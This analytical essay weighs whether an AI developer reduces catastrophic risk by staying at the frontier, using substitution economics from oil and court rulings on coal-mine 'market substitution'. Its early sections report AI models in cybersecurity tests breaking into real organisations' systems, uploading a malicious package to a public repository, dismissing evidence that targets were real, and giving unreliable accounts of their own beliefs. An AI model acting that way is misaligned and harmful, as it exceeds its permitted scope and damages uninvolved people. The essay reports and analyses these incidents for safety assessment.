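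Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems ran it.

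Meta announced a similar break-in on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed it to a configuration error too. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), it emerged in September that Google's Gemini had gained access to three websites by guessing during a test in May, and had treated the sites as within the scope of the exercise.

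OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind are the four highest-graded companies in the index. Their grades could not reflect these incidents because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before any of the four had disclosed them. Some of the incidents had already happened by then, including Google's, which dated from May, and one from January that Anthropic missed in its first search and found later.

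Ranking the companies by their number of disclosed incidents would be a mistake. A company that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. Google's incidents stayed out of public view for months, according to the full title of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). During those months, an outsider comparing public records would have thought Google safer than Anthropic because Anthropic had been more open.

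The incidents were also not independent, because the same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Gemini and the Claude models reached the internet. The shared contractor makes the incidents weaker evidence about any one company's carefulness, but it is relevant to *m*, because developers that use the same contractors and similar training methods are likely to fail in similar ways. Replacing one with another may therefore change the risk very little.

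Models from a single developer can differ in behaviour by more than the difference in the worked example. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did similar things about 30% of the time. The test was artificial and covered one kind of behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Even so, a developer that claims to be safer than its replacement needs to say which of its models it means and how long the advantage will last.

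### Estimates in a developer's own favour

A developer has to estimate *m* partly by judging itself, and its money, staff morale and founders' life's work depend on the answer. It can get the estimate wrong even if it is honest. Among people who consider starting an AI company for the sake of safety, those who most overestimate their advantage over existing developers are the most likely to go ahead. The founders of such companies will therefore tend to overestimate *m*, even if the average person who considered starting one estimated it correctly.

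Anthropic's account of its break-ins shows how hard it is for a developer to compare itself with a rival. In its July post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for its disclosure but called its own incidents "otherwise quite different". It had found them through a proactive review, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and its most recent model had stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and the comparison gave it "cautious optimism".

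By September Anthropic had changed its mind about some of this. It concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they had acted recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. When Anthropic reran the newest model from various points in the incident, the model kept attacking in most of the runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

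A company that cannot yet measure its own risk reliably cannot measure the ratio between that risk and a competitor's. Anthropic had far better access to its own models than to OpenAI's, but it still judged its own too favorably at first. Its testing before release had also shown no sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic made the first assessment in a hurry so that it could disclose quickly, and it deserves credit for publishing the correction.

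Mistakes about *r* also affect *m*. Suppose the developer in the worked example discovers that its gross risk is 0.6 points a year instead of 0.5, while its rival's stays at 0.75. Then *m* falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and at *s* = 0.9 the replacement term shrinks from −0.175 to −0.075. The developer can keep *m* at 1.5 only if it has reason to think it underestimated its rival's risk by the same proportion. After the summer of 2026 that was plausible for some rivals, but a developer has to show it separately.

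Developers' estimates can also be checked against one another. Suppose A and B would replace each other, and B is 1.5 times as risky as A. Then A's *m* is 1.5, and B's is 1 divided by 1.5, or about 0.67. If B also reported 1.5, then with a gross risk of 0.75 points and a substitution rate of 0.9, it would calculate a replacement term of about −0.26 points a year and claim that its work lowers the total risk, when the correct term is +0.30.

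The same reasoning applies to a longer chain. A might be right that B would replace it and be worse, and B might be right about C. But the riskiest developer in the industry has no worse competitor, so its claim must be false unless a still riskier newcomer is waiting to enter. The developers could all be right only if they are measuring different things. One may be better at preventing the design of biological weapons and another at keeping control of its models, and each may give more weight to its own strength. Any company forced to expand suddenly might also become more careless than it is now, which would raise *m* for everyone. But that effect would come from rapid growth, and it gives no developer grounds for thinking itself more careful than the rest.

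### Safety practices that rivals copied

A developer with no advantage over its replacement could still reduce total risk if *b* were large enough. In the worked example with *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.9, *b* would have to exceed 0.35 points a year to outweigh the developer's acceleration effect and replacement term. Developers often say they influence the rest of the industry for the better, and some evidence supports this.

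The clearest case is the spread of written safety policies, in which a company sets out how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), several companies began to publish them voluntarily in September 2023. Anthropic released one of the earliest, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a first-of-its-kind commitment. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. California law now requires large developers to publish such a policy, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Companies can also use one to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

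It is uncertain how much of this belongs in Anthropic's *b*. Governments organised the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have published policies of their own without Anthropic's example. A published policy also doesn't remove much risk if it commits a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reported a median score of 18% overall and 6% for measures against losing control of a model.

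According to the review, a company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. These provisions are public, so competitors could copy them, but they mostly have not. For example, Anthropic has an executive responsible for carrying out its policy, while eight of the other companies scored zero on having anyone comparable. OpenAI's committee for advising on safety decisions had no close equivalent elsewhere.

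Companies that were not at the frontier scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates which wrote its policy with SaferAI's help, commits to annual external audits, and the chipmaker NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. Promises may be easier to make for companies whose models are less dangerous. Still, a developer that says it must stay at the frontier to set an example should explain why these examples do not undermine that claim.

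Incident reviews may have spread faster. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and said the disclosure was the reason. It then encouraged other companies to do the same. Meta disclosed its own break-in within a week, but the published accounts don't show that Anthropic's request prompted it. The step from OpenAI to Anthropic is better evidence for *b* than most, because the company that copied the practice named its source. It led to improvements, including better monitoring and new tests before release. However, OpenAI deserves the credit for being open about its own failure, and nobody has estimated how much catastrophic risk the reviews removed.

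A developer's example can also lead others to weaken their safety commitments, which makes *b* negative. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Anthropic's influence is hard to establish. Google DeepMind had loosened its policy before Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, so some of the companies may have been responding to the same competition rather than to Anthropic.

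### What outsiders would need to see

A developer that claims to lower total risk should publish a range for each quantity in the formula, with the evidence behind it. For *r*, this means the estimated probability and severity of each kind of catastrophe over a stated period. None of the twelve policies the SaferAI researchers reviewed contained such estimates for the risks it covered. A developer should also report how accurate its past predictions were, including any dangerous behaviour its tests missed.

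To estimate *s* and *m*, the developer should name the rivals it expects to replace it and say how much each would supply, how soon, and how dangerous each rival's version would be. Where possible, it should run the same tests on its own models and theirs, and publish all the results, including those that favour a rival. Tests of released models won't show what companies do with unreleased ones, so this part of the estimate needs a wide range unless the rivals cooperate.

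The developer should support *b* with particular practices, the names of the companies that adopted them, the dates, and some reason to think those companies would not have adopted them anyway. It should also list the occasions on which its example weakened standards, and treat *a* the same way.

Outsiders also need enough access to challenge these figures. None of the twelve policies that the SaferAI researchers scored contained a promise to let external evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of its four break-ins. Such an investigation can improve an estimate of *r*, but estimating *m* requires competitors' records, which one company cannot open.

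The ranges matter more than the central figures. In the example with a contribution of +0.025, a 4% error in *m* could change the sign, and nobody can estimate the relative danger of two AI companies that precisely. If a developer's range runs from well below zero to well above it, the developer does not know whether its work makes the world safer, and it should say so publicly.

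## How much of what one developer withholds its rivals would supply

Energy economists have long estimated substitution rates, because governments and courts want to know whether leaving oil in the ground lowers emissions or only moves production elsewhere. They call the share of withheld oil that other producers replace "market leakage" and calculate it from how strongly sellers and buyers respond to price.

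Suppose a supplier withdraws a small quantity of oil and the price rises. Other suppliers then produce more, because wells that were barely worth running now pay, and buyers use less. The price settles when the extra production and the reduced use together equal the quantity withdrawn. The replaced share is therefore about:

**s = e_s / (e_s + |e_d|)**

Here *e_s* is the other suppliers' elasticity, the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%. The buyers' elasticity, *e_d*, is negative because they buy less when the price rises, and the bars mean we ignore the minus sign.

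Take *e_s* = 0.6 and *e_d* = −0.3 in a market of 100 million barrels a day. If a supplier withdraws 900,000 barrels, the price has to rise by 1%. Other suppliers then add 600,000 barrels and buyers give up 300,000, so rivals replace two thirds of the withdrawn oil.

Rivals replace everything a developer withholds only if they can supply unlimited amounts at a constant price, or if buyers ignore price completely. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, consider both conditions implausible for oil, although people have used the claim of perfect substitution to defend drilling in the United States. If the first condition held, the oil price would never respond to demand. The second fails because buyers do respond to price, for example by driving less or switching to electric cars.

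### Estimates for oil

Prest and colleagues collected 21 published estimates of the demand elasticity, which ranged from −0.12 to −0.53 and averaged −0.33. Their nine estimates of the supply elasticity ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 and averaged 0.42. The two averages give a substitution rate of 56%, and the most extreme pairings give 32% and 82%. The mean across 10,000 random pairs was 57%. The elasticities are long-run because neither drillers nor drivers can change much within a few months. Nobody can observe the substitution rate directly, because no one can trace extra production in one country to a closed well in another.

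The researchers also allowed for replacement oil that is cleaner or dirtier, their equivalent of *m*. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kg of greenhouse gas emissions from well to exhaust pipe, compared with 520 kg for an average barrel, so *m* is 0.8 if average oil replaces it. With *s* at 0.57, our replacement term gives a saving of 650 × (1 − 0.57 × 0.8), or about 350 kg. Prest and colleagues got the same result from their simulations. If other oil sands fields supply the replacement, the saving falls to 280 kg.

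Withdrawing oil lowered total emissions in almost 99% of the 1.53 million simulations. Emissions generally failed to fall only when the substitution rate was above 75% and the replacement was much dirtier, as when oil sands alone replace light oil. A developer that makes the "better us" argument is claiming that its case is a similar exception, in which withdrawing would not lower total risk.

In *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, Erickson and Lazarus (2014) applied a simple model of this kind to a proposed pipeline for Canadian oil. According to their institute, SEI, they found that each extra barrel would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels, so it would displace 0.4 barrels from other suppliers. They estimated that the pipeline would add between almost nothing and 110 million tonnes of emissions a year. The US State Department, which ignored the effect on the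 world oil market, had estimated 1 to 27 million.

Their range is wide mainly because nobody knew how much extra oil the pipeline would lead producers to extract. If producers would have shipped the same oil by another route, the pipeline changed little, whatever the elasticities were. In a reply to critics, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) acknowledged deep uncertainties but argued that too few assessments of fossil fuel projects considered market effects at all.

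Withholding supply can have a large benefit even when others replace much of it. Prest (2022), in *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands*, modelled a ban on new oil and gas leases on US government land. He found that, after subtracting replacement supply, the ban would still cut emissions by about a quarter as much as the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's main policy for power stations, was originally expected to.

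Oil estimates should not be reused for coal, because coal is bulky and costly to move, so a mine's competitors depend more on its location. A power station that burns less coal may burn more gas instead, and estimates for coal have to include the emissions from that gas.

### Why an AI developer is unlike an oil field

When an AI developer closes, others can still use its chips, whereas the oil in a closed field stays underground. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from a research group that tracks the industry, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic stopped, much of that capacity could go to its rivals. They would probably want it, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Some of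 Anthropic's staff would take their knowledge to competitors, and its customers' money would help pay for the competitors' next models.

The substitution rate therefore depends heavily on what happens to the departing developer's chips. Suppose rivals cannot get new chips quickly, so *e_s* is only 0.1, and buyers cut their use by 1% for each 1% rise in price. Rivals then replace about 9% of the developer's output if its chips stand idle, but nearly all of it if they take over the chips and run them equally well. These elasticities are invented, since nobody has good estimates for frontier AI.

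David Krueger's proposal to restrict chips is more promising than a single company's withdrawal because rivals cannot replace a developer's work without computing power. On the related problem of fossil fuels, *Partners, Not Rivals* shows that governments can eliminate leakage by cutting supply and demand together by equal amounts.

Even with enough chips, a replacement needs money, expertise and time. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and that spending has since grown about fourfold each year. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to the same Epoch AI collection. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Many companies could therefore supply a good model to a departing developer's customers,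 but few could pay for the next frontier model.

The formula also assumes a small change in the supply of a uniform product. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they watch one another as well as prices (whether one developer's withdrawal would change its rivals' intentions is a separate question). Harm from oil is roughly proportional to barrels burned, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe may depend more on what the most capable model can do than on how many tokens people buy. For dangerous new capabilities, it is more useful to ask how much later they would arrive without the developer.

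### How far behind the rivals are

The leading developers' models are very close in capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.

The order also changes quickly. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, while Google's best model scored 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a newer Google model 60 points, one more than Opus 5.5, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI had passed both.

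Users can barely tell the leading developers' models apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 rating points of one another on a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers. Under the standard rating formula, a 22-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. Such votes are good evidence about where customers would go, but weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities.

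Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight scores on December 3 and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar comparisons for general ability and for hacking. Two government bodies have run their own tests: CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

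| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Source | Time behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | Raschka | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | General | Raschka | 6 months |
| Best available, January–May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | General | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

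Some of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights in November, and the gap had grown to 93 days by December because no better open-weight model had appeared.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend more on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private data in October, the measured gap grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimates are probably closer to the truth. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. But UK AISI's own tests suggest that the hacking gap, which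 was six to ten months through most of 2025, has since narrowed.

All these comparisons use released models, and a developer may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They also measure how far followers trail while the leader is still working. Followers learn from the leader's published research, and some use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If followers depend this much on the leader, its withdrawal would slow them too, and the delay would be longer than today's gap. The chips it freed for rivals would shorten the delay.

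### What a delay is worth

If a rival releases an equivalent product six months after the developer would have, withholding it still delays the risk by six months. If the developer's gross risk is 0.5 percentage points a year, as in the earlier worked example, the delay avoids 0.25 points of risk over any fixed period that includes those months. This figure excludes any benefit from safety work done in the meantime.

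The substitution rate, *s*, depends on the period we choose. If an equally risky rival replaces none of what the developer withholds for six months and all of it afterwards, *s* is 0.5 over the first year but 0.9 over five years. The avoided risk is the same in both cases, because half of one year and 10% of five years are both six months. A developer that estimates its substitution rate at 90% should therefore state the period the estimate covers.

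Six months is too long an estimate for the delay if only one leader withdraws, however. In Epoch AI's data, open-weight models lag by four months, which corresponds to 8 points on its index, so the 2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 corresponds to about one month. At 0.5 percentage points of risk a year, a month's delay avoids about 0.04 percentage points. For a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, that is about 40,000 expected deaths. If all the leading closed developers stopped, the delay would be several months, because the next models to reach the frontier would have to come from the companies in the table.

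A delay may also only postpone the risk. If the rival's system is just as dangerous when it arrives, and for just as long, the dangerous period starts and ends six months later. People gain six safer months, but the total risk they face is unchanged. To lower the total, someone has to use the time well. For example, if six months of extra safety research cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.45 points a year for the next five years, it would avoid another 0.25 points and double the value of the delay.

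AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. This is a good argument for delaying the release of open weights, but a weaker one for delaying the first closed model, because defenders need that model to prepare. Defenders also have to act quickly. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

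The main argument against delay is that it may only give the lead to someone else. A careful developer with a six-month lead can spend some of it on extra testing and still be first, but a less careful rival may not use a lead that way. Suppose the careful developer withdraws, and the rival releases a system six months after the developer would have. The rival's system is 1.5 times as risky, adding 0.75 points of risk a year instead of 0.5. The delay avoids 0.25 points, but the rival's system then adds an extra 0.25 points each year. One year after the rival's release the benefit is gone, and from then on the withdrawal has increased the total risk.

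That calculation is sound, but it depends heavily on how much riskier the rival is. If the rival's system is only 1.05 times as risky, the benefit lasts for ten years, by which time the estimates of both companies' risk would be badly out of date. The developer also needs a lead and has to use it for testing. A company one month ahead can add at most a month of testing before a rival catches up.

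If one American company withdrew today, the lead would almost certainly pass to another American company. When Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models, American companies had built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The warning that China would take over applies only if all the American leaders stopped. Judging by the table, Chinese developers would then need roughly three to eight months to reach today's frontier, and perhaps longer without American models to learn from.

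## How courts have treated the same argument for coal, oil and gas projects

Coal and oil companies have made the replaceability argument in court for about twenty years, under the name "market substitution". They argue, for example, that if a government refuses one mine, customers will buy the same coal from another, so the refusal will not reduce emissions. Australian critics call this the "drug dealer's defence". Several Australian courts accepted the argument before 2019, and judges in Australia, the United States and England have since rejected particular versions of it. Most of these judges found that a company or agency had not proved there would be replacement supply, or had reasoned badly about it. They did not object in principle to subtracting the emissions from replacement supply.

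The outcome of a case depends partly on the court's powers. Some Australian courts decide for themselves whether a mine should go ahead, or advise the minister who decides. American and English courts usually consider only whether officials reached their decision lawfully, so officials who lose can correct their reasoning and approve the same project again.

### Rocky Hill

In 2017 a New South Wales planning commission refused to let Gloucester Resources dig an open-cut coal mine at Rocky Hill, in a scenic valley near the town of Gloucester. The company planned to extract 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, most of it coking coal, which steelmakers use to turn iron ore into iron. The company appealed to the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, which could decide the application afresh. Chief Judge Brian Preston refused it again in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*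 (2019).

The project would have released at least 37.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, about 95% of them when customers burned the coal. The company's economist, Brian Fisher, argued that steelmakers have few alternatives to coking coal and that countries such as India would need more steel. He said that if Australian mines did not meet the demand, investors would open mines in India or Indonesia instead. This is the "no difference" version of the replaceability argument. Fisher also made the "better us" version. He said Australian mines have some of the highest environmental standards in the world, so moving production abroad could raise emissions (carbon leakage).

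Two experts on the coal market disagreed about future demand. The company's witness, a consultant named Manley, expected seaborne trade in coking coal to grow from 300 million tonnes a year to 370 million by 2035. Tim Buckley, an analyst called by a local group that opposed the mine, cited an International Energy Agency scenario in which demand for coking coal falls by 39% between 2016 and 2040. Manley doubted that this scenario would occur. But both agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand, even for coal with Rocky Hill's unusual properties.

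Preston used this agreement to reject the leakage claim. If other Australian mines would supply the coal, production would not move to countries with lower standards. He also found no certainty that India or Indonesia would open new mines to replace Rocky Hill. India had taxed coal and tightened its pollution rules, and developing countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. The company had also offered no evidence of how its coal compared in price with the alternatives, which would affect how much of Rocky Hill's coal they would replace.

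Preston's reasoning is in some tension. If other Australian mines could meet all the demand, they might have replaced Rocky Hill's coal tonne for tonne, which would defeat the "better us" version of the argument but support the "no difference" version. Yet Preston also said that refusing the mine would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions. Both statements can be true if the other mines would have replaced only part of the coal, but he did not estimate how much. He found that the company had not proved its case, which is weaker than finding that substitution would not happen.

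Preston then gave a reason that does not depend on the coal market. He wrote that once an authority has found a project's impact unacceptable, the possibility of another project doing the same damage is no reason to approve it: "The environmental impact remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused."

This resembles the side constraints that some philosophers place on harming people, and it is more convincing for some harms than for others. A pit beside Gloucester would spoil the view for the people who live there, whatever happened in Indonesia. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the company could reply that judging whether its emissions are acceptable requires knowing how much they add to the total. An AI catastrophe that spread worldwide would be more like the carbon dioxide. Preston also called the alternative project "hypothetical and uncertain", so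 it is unclear what he would have said about one that was certain to go ahead.

He was influenced by Dutch courts, which had ordered their government to cut emissions faster in a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation. The government had argued that the Netherlands could not solve the problem alone. In 2018 the Hague Court of Appeal replied that if this were a valid defence, every state could avoid acting by pointing to the others.

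Preston said he would have refused the Rocky Hill mine for its planning, visual and social impacts alone, and that its emissions were a further reason to refuse it. The company did not appeal. Later in 2019, a state commission also rejected the market substitution argument when it refused another coal mine, at Bylong.

### Two American agencies

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to compare a major project's effects with those of a "no action" alternative before approving it. Replaceability arguments depend on the same comparison. An agency may still choose the more harmful option if it discloses the harm and gives rational reasons. Courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", but they normally defer to an agency on technical matters within its expertise.

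*WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (Tenth Circuit, 2017) concerned four leases the Bureau had approved for about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced almost a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to roughly 6% of American emissions in 2008. The Bureau concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference because it assumed other mines would supply the same amount of coal, a substitution rate of 100%.

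The judges found nothing in the agency's records to support this. The Bureau had not examined how much coal other mines could produce, how fast, or at what price. It had written that the replacement coal would probably cost more, but had not considered that power companies might then buy less. One of its main sources, a government energy forecast, included a scenario with higher mining and transport costs. In that scenario, coal cost 52% more in 2030 than in the main forecast, and Americans used 16% less of it. Use therefore fell by roughly 0.3% for each 1% rise in price, close to the average estimate for oil.

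On appeal, Wyoming argued that neighbouring mines in the same low-cost region would replace the coal, so the price need not rise. This was a better argument than the Bureau's, but the Bureau had never made it and had instead pointed to mines outside the region in its statements.

The judges rejected the agency's evidence and held that the assumption would have been irrational even with more data behind it, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. They did not object to counting replacement coal or require the agency to use a computer model of the market. They also left the leases in place. Companies were already mining three of the four tracts, and the Bureau could in principle approve all of them again with a better explanation.

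Three years later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management made the "better us" version of the argument for Liberty, a plan it had approved to extract about 120 million barrels of oil off the coast of Alaska. It estimated that the project would cause 64.57 million tonnes of emissions, but that not drilling would cause 89.94 million, because the replacement oil would come from places with weaker environmental protection and travel further.

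In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), environmental groups objected to the agency's method of comparing the Liberty oil project's emissions with those of its substitutes. The Ninth Circuit rejected that objection and accepted that a net comparison can give officials a sound basis for choosing. But it overturned the approval because the agency had assumed that foreign oil consumption would be the same with or without the project. Extra oil lowers the world price, so foreign buyers use more. The agency said this effect would be negligible but cited no evidence, although the challengers had supplied studies estimating it, including Erickson and Lazarus's work on the Keystone XL pipeline.

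The agency's result was unusual. It put emissions from replacement energy at 1.39 times those from Liberty, so *s·m* in the earlier formula was 1.39. At the 57% average substitution rate that Prest and colleagues found for oil, the replacement would have to be about 2.4 times as polluting as Liberty's oil. The Ninth Circuit called the conclusion counterintuitive and required the agency either to estimate foreign emissions or to explain thoroughly why it could not.

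Both rulings now carry less weight. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah, that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream. It also told courts to defer more to agencies' choices about what to study. Agencies can now argue that they need not count the emissions from burning the fuel. This may let them avoid the question of substitution, but it does not make it more plausible to assume 100% substitution.

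### Waratah

The Land Court of Queensland examined the argument most thoroughly, in *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd & Ors (No 6)* (2022). Waratah Coal wanted to mine coal in the Galilee Basin and export it to power stations in Southeast Asia, which would release 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2029 and 2051. The company said the mine would not change total emissions, or would reduce them by displacing dirtier coal. After a hearing of more than a month, the court's president, Fleur Kingham, recommended refusing the project.

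Manley, who had testified for the mining company at Rocky Hill, was also a witness in this case. He and the other market expert, Ms Wilson, agreed that existing suppliers could meet demand if the government refused the mine. But neither said that substitution would be perfect or estimated how much there would be.

They described several obstacles to it. Engineers design a power station's boilers for a particular kind of coal, and the wrong kind can damage them. Manley thought long-term contracts probably covered 70% to 85% of coal. When a new mine opens, its competitors may cut their prices instead of closing, so the new coal adds to the total. Wilson said Waratah's mine could increase consumption in this way, and Manley did not disagree.

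Kingham also found that Waratah had changed its description of the market to suit each argument. It counted every kind of coal used in power stations when it claimed that others would replace its coal, but only high-grade coal like its own when it claimed that customers needed the mine. If high-grade coal was the real competition, the mine would mostly displace coal with similar emissions. Climate experts said the difference in emissions was material only in comparison with brown coal, so the "better us" version of the argument failed.

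She concluded that perfect substitution was "not likely" but that some was possible. She did not reject counting substitution in principle, but she said it was unclear how a decision either way would affect total coal use. The evidence could not support reducing the emissions figure, so she weighed the full 1.58 billion tonnes of emissions against the mine's benefits. Waratah had asked her to give full weight to the economic benefits of selling the coal, and she thought she must then give full weight to the harms of burning it.

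That comparison is fair for some benefits but not all. If Indonesian mines would have supplied the same power stations, Waratah could not claim Southeast Asia's electricity supply as a benefit of its mine. But without the mine, Queensland would have lost the royalties, because Indonesia would have collected them instead.

The ruling was a recommendation to the officials who would make the final decision. Resources Review's *Waratah Coal drops appeal against Land Court refusal for Galilee project* reports that ministers and departments had always followed such recommendations, and that Waratah Coal withdrew its challenge. The Conversation's *This case has made legal history* described market substitution as a "previously entrenched argument" in Australian law and policy.

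### Whitehaven

In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled in the *Finch* case that a council should have assessed the emissions from burning oil before approving new wells in Surrey. The majority cited a United Nations estimate that each barrel left in the ground reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run. That implies a substitution rate of 40% to 80%, close to the range that Prest and colleagues found.

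Three months later, in the High Court case *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Levelling Up* (2024), Mr Justice Holgate cancelled the planning permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, in north-west England. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Cumbria Coal Mine Permission Quashed on Four Grounds* (2024), it was the first judgment to apply *Finch*. The government had already conceded the case, so only the company, West Cumbria Mining, defended the permission.

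The company had argued that its coal would replace coal mined elsewhere, so global emissions would not rise. *High Court rules planning permission for Cumbrian coal mine was unlawful* (2024) reports that Holgate found it "impossible to reconcile the inconsistencies" in the government's treatment of this claim. According to Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission*, he found the approach both inconsistent and irrational. He was therefore criticising the minister's reasoning, and his ruling does not prevent a future applicant from arguing for substitution with better evidence.

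*Finch*, however, made it harder to use such an argument to avoid assessing a project's emissions. Holgate held, in a passage reproduced in Leigh Day's *Coal Mining*, that the emissions from burning Whitehaven's coal were a significant likely effect of the mine and that officials had to assess them before deciding. An applicant may still argue that other mines would have caused the same emissions, but it must first disclose the emissions from its own coal.

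### Rulings in favour of substitution

Queensland's Land Court, which advised against Waratah's mine, had accepted the argument in earlier cases. In 2014 it considered Alpha, another proposed coal mine in the Galilee Basin, and found that power stations would burn the same amount of coal whether or not Alpha opened. It reached a similar conclusion in 2015 about Carmichael, a larger mine in the same region. Queensland's Court of Appeal let the Alpha decision stand in 2016.

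These rulings are hard to dismiss as errors of law. The New South Wales Land and Environment Court noted that the Court of Appeal had allowed emissions from burning the coal to be considered. The judges in the Alpha case did consider them, but reached a different result because they had different evidence about the market. In the early 2010s many forecasters expected Asian demand for coal to keep growing, whereas by 2022 Kingham had heard that it was likely to fall. When demand is shrinking, a new mine is less likely to supply coal that another producer would otherwise have supplied.

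Australia's federal courts have been more willing to leave the question to ministers. In May 2024 the Full Federal Court dismissed a challenge to the environment minister's handling of two coal mine expansions in New South Wales. The minister had reasoned that other coal would probably be available if the expansions did not go ahead. The judges ruled only that she had acted lawfully, so their decision is weak evidence that her reasoning was correct.

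In July 2025, however, the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that planners had unlawfully approved one of those expansions, at Mount Pleasant, without considering how climate change caused by all its emissions would affect the local area. The ruling strengthens Preston's view that a mine's emissions matter even if customers burn the coal abroad, though the court did not base its decision on substitution.

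Shell won the most important recent ruling in favour of the argument. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the company to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell said that competitors would take over any sales it gave up, but the judges doubted this and held that it would not excuse the company even if true. In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on a percentage for an individual company. It also found that a limit on Shell's sales might achieve nothing.

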